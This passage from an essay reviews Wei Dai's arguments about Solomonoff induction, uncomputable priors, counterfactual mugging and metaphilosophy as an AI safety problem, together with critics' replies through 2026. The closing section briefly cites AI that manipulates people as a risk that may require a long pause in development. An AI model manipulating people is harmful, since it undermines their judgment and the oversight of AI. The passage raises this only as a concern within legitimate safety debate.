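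Yudkowsky also changed his position slightly. He found it potentially convincing that in an uncomputable world, a machine that stored its beliefs as sentences of logic might make better decisions than AIXI, but he didn't think it would predict its data better. Dai replied that it could do that too if it could write its forecasts as symbols, such as "the probability of a 1 is the ith bit of BB(100)". A commenter pointed out that BB(100) is a single number, so some program prints it. Dai changed the example to BB(2^100), which a person can write in a few characters but a program can specify only by including something like a machine with 2^100 states. As in his earlier examples, nobody can work out the forecast's value.

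### Changing one's own rules

Dai's second example of something the machine couldn't detect is that Bayesian updating is sometimes a mistake. The example comes from a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once you see tails and update, you can no longer win the $10,000, and paying just loses $100. An agent that always updates before choosing therefore refuses to pay, and Omega, who can predict this, never gives it anything.

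This example supports Dai's argument less than the oracle does, because the machine can notice the problem by its own standards. If it thinks about the puzzle before the toss, it can calculate that it would gain by rewriting itself to pay. One commenter described an AI that rewrites itself in this way, but only for puzzles in which Omega examines it after the rewrite. If Omega had examined it earlier, the AI would see no gain in changing and would act as before. It changes its behaviour where it expects to gain, but never concludes that its original rule was wrong.

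The commenter's AI also shows what is missing in the case of the prior. Another critic asked what it could mean for a Bayesian machine to realise that its prior is wrong, when the prior fixes how all its beliefs change. Dai could reply that this is the problem, since people can discuss the prior itself, while a pure utility maximiser would neither ask what it ought to believe nor listen to anyone's answer. But this is only true of a machine with a permanently fixed prior, and a critic who thought the whole discussion pointless doubted that anyone would build such a machine.

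### An impostor with very long proofs

Some readers doubted that people could do better than the machine, because no test can distinguish a real oracle from every fake. One of them proposed a fake that outputs "halts" whenever some formal system S can prove in fewer than 3^^^3 bits that the program halts. This fake is computable, so the universal prior gives it a positive probability. It is right about every program that anyone could check by running it.

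Another commenter found a way to expose the fake, using a program P that searches all proofs in S shorter than 3^^^3 bits for a proof that P itself halts. If P finds one, it loops forever, and otherwise it halts. If S proves only true statements, no such proof exists, because P would find it and loop, making the proved statement false. So P halts, and the fake wrongly outputs "never halts".

The testers don't have to run P, because they know from the argument above that it halts. This answers a critic's objection that P couldn't finish its search within the lifetime of the universe. The test's weakness is that the testers must guess S or find a stronger system that includes it. A fake based on a still stronger system would pass, as would one with an extra rule to catch tricks like P. The commenter who proposed the fake asked how anyone could be sure they had tried every system.

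Tests still can't rule out every fake oracle, so someone who ends up believing in the oracle must have given oracles some probability from the start. This weakens the inference that she can revise her prior in a way the machine can't, because she may just have started with a broader one.

### Whether there is one ability

Dai thought it strange that people can do philosophy, since it would hardly have helped our ancestors find food or raise children. He offered three explanations. Almost all minds might be able to do philosophy, with utility maximisers as a rare exception. Evolution might have produced the ability as a side effect of something else, or we might just have been lucky.

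One commenter parodied the argument by replacing philosophy with astronomy. In the parody, our talent for astronomy must be a deep mystery too, because evolution couldn't have selected for a future need to study galaxies and a webcam can't make out distant stars. This is an effective reply to the idea that philosophy needs a special explanation. Eyes that evolved to spot predators can also see stars, and minds that evolved to win arguments or notice similarities might also manage some philosophy. But the parody doesn't solve the practical problem, because someone who wants a camera that can photograph stars still has to know what the webcam lacks.

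Another commenter worried that people might have philosophical blind spots they could never notice, as the utility maximiser does. For example, some devout Catholics believed that wondering whether God exists would send them to hell, which stopped them from examining that belief. Dai thought there was a reasonable chance that people have no permanent blind spots, because a single general ability to philosophise might overcome them all, given enough intelligence.

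A commenter suggested the opposite explanation, that people rely on many unrelated rules of thumb that never all fail in the same place. Someone then asked what decides between the rules when they disagree, and whether that process should count as philosophical ability. The answer affects the last step of Dai's argument. A theory of one general ability might be short enough to write down and program, but if people instead use hundreds of overlapping habits, a designer might have to copy them without understanding them.

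One reader returned to the discussion eight years later with a compromise. The reader suggested that people like to find simple approximations to complicated things, and that philosophy comes from applying this habit to their own decisions. A creature that made decisions differently could have the same skill but arrive at different philosophical ideas. On this view, Dai might be right that philosophical skill is almost universal but wrong that its results are independent of human minds.

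### Two other readings of the failures

Dai treats the failures as signs that we still need to find a better theory of induction, but one commenter replied that Dai had only found a way to construct a counterexample. For any system of description, the same method produces a truth that the system leaves out, so it can't be a reason to prefer one system to another. The commenter argued that at some point we have to forbid certain concepts and stop.

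Sterkenburg proved that no method of prediction can learn every pattern at its own level of computability. This makes the objection much stronger, because it means there is no correct universal prior for a machine to find, however long it searches.

The result also applies to algorithms for philosophy. A program that did philosophy and used it to state computable probabilities would be another computable predictor, so it would fail on a sequence like Putnam's. An account of philosophy that a machine can run therefore can't produce a universal method of prediction. It would have to be useful for something else, such as choosing goals, decision rules or concepts.

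Rathmanner and Hutter would reject the first step of Dai's argument. They think that universal induction remains the ideal, that uncomputable environments make no difference to its predictions, and that its remaining faults, such as the arbitrary choice of universal machine, are technical. This is a good answer to the alien box, where the missing belief hardly affects the forecasts. It is less convincing for the copied observer, who wants to know which copy she is, and for the robot under the anvil, whose hypotheses leave out its own computer.

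### The open problems of 2012

Two years later Dai listed his worries in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, beginning with the arguments from Tarski's theorem and Berry's paradox. He thought Solomonoff induction was clearly on the right track, but he had puzzled over its problems for several years without much progress. A reader asked whether he meant that some other method could do better in an uncomputable universe. Dai said yes, and added that any formal theory of induction we could come up with would have a similar problem, or at least any of the kinds his arguments cover. This is close to Sterkenburg's conclusion, but Dai presented it as a puzzle.

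The remaining questions on the list are about what the theory is for. Dai asked whether an AI that approximated universal induction might do as well as any other agent we could build, even though some of its beliefs would be wrong. If so, the oracle example gives designers little reason to worry. He also asked whether the universal prior is an ideal or just a good approximation to one, and how the theory applies to people, whose perceptions don't come as strings of symbols. Finally, he asked what the theory implies about particular questions, such as whether we live in a simulation or in a universe without a creator.

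Wei Dai also asked whether complexity is objective, given that it depends on the choice of universal machine. A commenter observed that every language has a bias. English makes it easy to describe minds with purposes, while Turing machines favour worlds made of discrete cells. The commenter suggested measuring the distance between two languages by the length of a program that translates one into the other, and letting probability flow between them, so that languages easy to reach from many others would gain weight. Another reader compared this to a random walk that settles into a stable pattern of visits. Some random walks never settle, and the reader couldn't tell whether this one would.

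One reader proposed assuming that physics contains nothing uncomputable, because if it did, we should probably give up anyway. The reply was that giving up isn't a well-defined strategy. Another reader suggested studying how people invented the concept of uncomputability, to understand how an AI might invent it and then consider uncomputable physics. This proposal comes closest of any in the discussion to metaphilosophy, because it involves studying how people came to doubt a theory rather than looking for a better prior.

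Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later worked on several of the same gaps. Their work included the theory of logical induction and Bensinger's posts on naturalized induction. It is hard to tell how much of this work Dai's list inspired, since Yudkowsky had raised the anvil problem independently. *My take on agent foundations: formalizing metaphilosophical competence*, a 2018 post, described the institute's kind of research in Dai's terms. These projects produced better formal theories of reasoning, but none of them explains how people noticed that the old theories weren't good enough.

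### What an account of philosophy would have to do

Dai returned to that question in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). According to *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?*, an introduction to his ideas, the danger is an AI with bad assumptions about ethics, decision theory, infinity or the computability of the universe, but enough practical intelligence to cause a disaster. People have made progress on such subjects, but they have no procedure that guarantees more. Dai hoped that a better understanding of philosophy would lead to a formal method for making progress, which programmers could build into what he called a "white-box metaphilosophical AI". The alternative is for the AI to learn philosophy from people, but then its designers might never understand what it had learned.

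A formal account of philosophy would have to be explicit enough to program and still work on questions its designers had never thought of. Dai compared philosophy to a debate in which either side can always add another argument. He also compared it to a kind of Turing machine, described by Schmidhuber, that may change what it has already printed. Such a machine solves a problem if its output eventually stops changing, but an observer cannot tell which change is the last.

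If philosophy works like this, an AI couldn't use even a perfect account of it to determine when an answer is final, and would still have to decide when to act. One reader asked what "solving" metaphilosophy could then mean, and whether it would be a dead end or the ability to answer any question. Dai raised the subject again in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023). A commenter who shared many of his concerns found the concept "hopelessly broad", arguing that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it.

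### From the prior to training

In November 2025 Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which links to both the 2010 post and the 2012 list. A problem is legible if decision-makers can recognise it as a problem. Dai has also urged philosophers to spend their time making the philosophical problems in AI safety more legible to AI researchers and decision-makers, since attacking the problems directly is very hard. He still refers people to his 2019 post to explain his pessimism.

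In 2026 he discussed the subject with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for very capable AI. They considered whether we need to solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. They also asked whether leading AI systems' skill in philosophy and strategy must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

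This is a different worry from the one Dai had in 2010. Today's language models learn from human writing and have no explicit universal prior. They can discuss halting oracles and the faults of Solomonoff's theory as people do, so the claim that a machine couldn't consider these ideas doesn't apply to them. The difficulty now is training and checking them on philosophy, because most philosophical answers can't be tested the way a proof or a program can.

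In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog agrees that this is the biggest part of the challenge, but is more hopeful that people can get AI to do good philosophy. Another episode of the Forethought podcast covers letting AI systems evaluate their own reasoning repeatedly and looking for convergence, which Moorhouse doubts works well enough. The episode also raises the problem of how we would recognise an AI better at philosophy than any human, when we have trouble judging philosophy beyond our own level.

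chelsea (2026), another blogger, objected that Dai's conversation with Moorhouse seems to assume moral realism, the view that moral questions have objectively correct answers. This may be a fair criticism of the conversation, but the 2010 argument doesn't need that assumption. Dai suggested there that ethics might have no objective truths, and he rested his case on probability and decision theory.

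### Whether people are good enough at philosophy

In 2010 Dai was impressed that people could do philosophy at all. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026), he lists being bad at philosophy among the flaws that make people unfit to build or oversee powerful AI. He adds that people don't realise how bad they are, and that they don't know how to fix this even in principle, because they don't understand the nature of philosophy. He hopes that they have somehow made progress over a very long time, and might continue if nobody gains the power to stop the process. The post doesn't rely on the universal prior, so someone who rejects the oracle example can still accept its conclusion.

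The philosopher Toby Ord, who had earlier proposed a "Long Reflection" before humanity makes irreversible choices, replied that he was very sympathetic but not fully convinced. He wasn't sure how to give the claim that people are bad at philosophy a definite meaning. He is also more optimistic than Dai, because philosophy has made great progress in three thousand years, often with only a few people free to work on it. He expects people to reach good answers if they avoid the traps, and would ideally give them thousands of years. Dai thinks the traps are harder to avoid, because people with the flaws he lists might end the process early out of overconfidence.

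Another commenter rejected Dai's picture of ethics as an unfinished research project. The commenter argued that morality began as rules that helped tribes survive. Theories like utilitarianism are rough summaries of those rules, on this view, so their failures don't show that people have missed a hidden truth. The commenter thought the real obstacle was political, since people are bad at coordinating on a large scale, and more reflection wouldn't fix that.

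Commenters on the post also debated whether reflection has a correct answer to find. One compared it to factoring a 2,048-bit number. Someone might search for a hundred years with the best method available, find only the factors 2 and 7, and still be wrong about the rest. A sceptic replied that a number has its factors whatever method we use, while our values may be nothing more than what we arrive at by a process we endorse. Dai's 2010 argument depends on the same distinction. A machine's prior can be wrong if the right prior, like a number's factors, doesn't depend on our methods. If the right prior is only what we would arrive at by a process we endorse, the machine's prior may merely differ from ours.

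The disagreement matters in practice because Dai thinks the work needs a lot of time. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he argues that some risks from AI probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in its development, perhaps of several decades. One of his examples is AI that manipulates people, since defending against it may require solving metaphilosophy. One critic supports some work on metaphilosophy but wants its aim to be much narrower, and worries that people will use a problem with no solution to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a pause. Others suspect that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there may be no right preferences. One reader thought this made the work more urgent, because people would then have to choose which ways of doing philosophy they endorse before they hand philosophy over to machines smarter than themselves.
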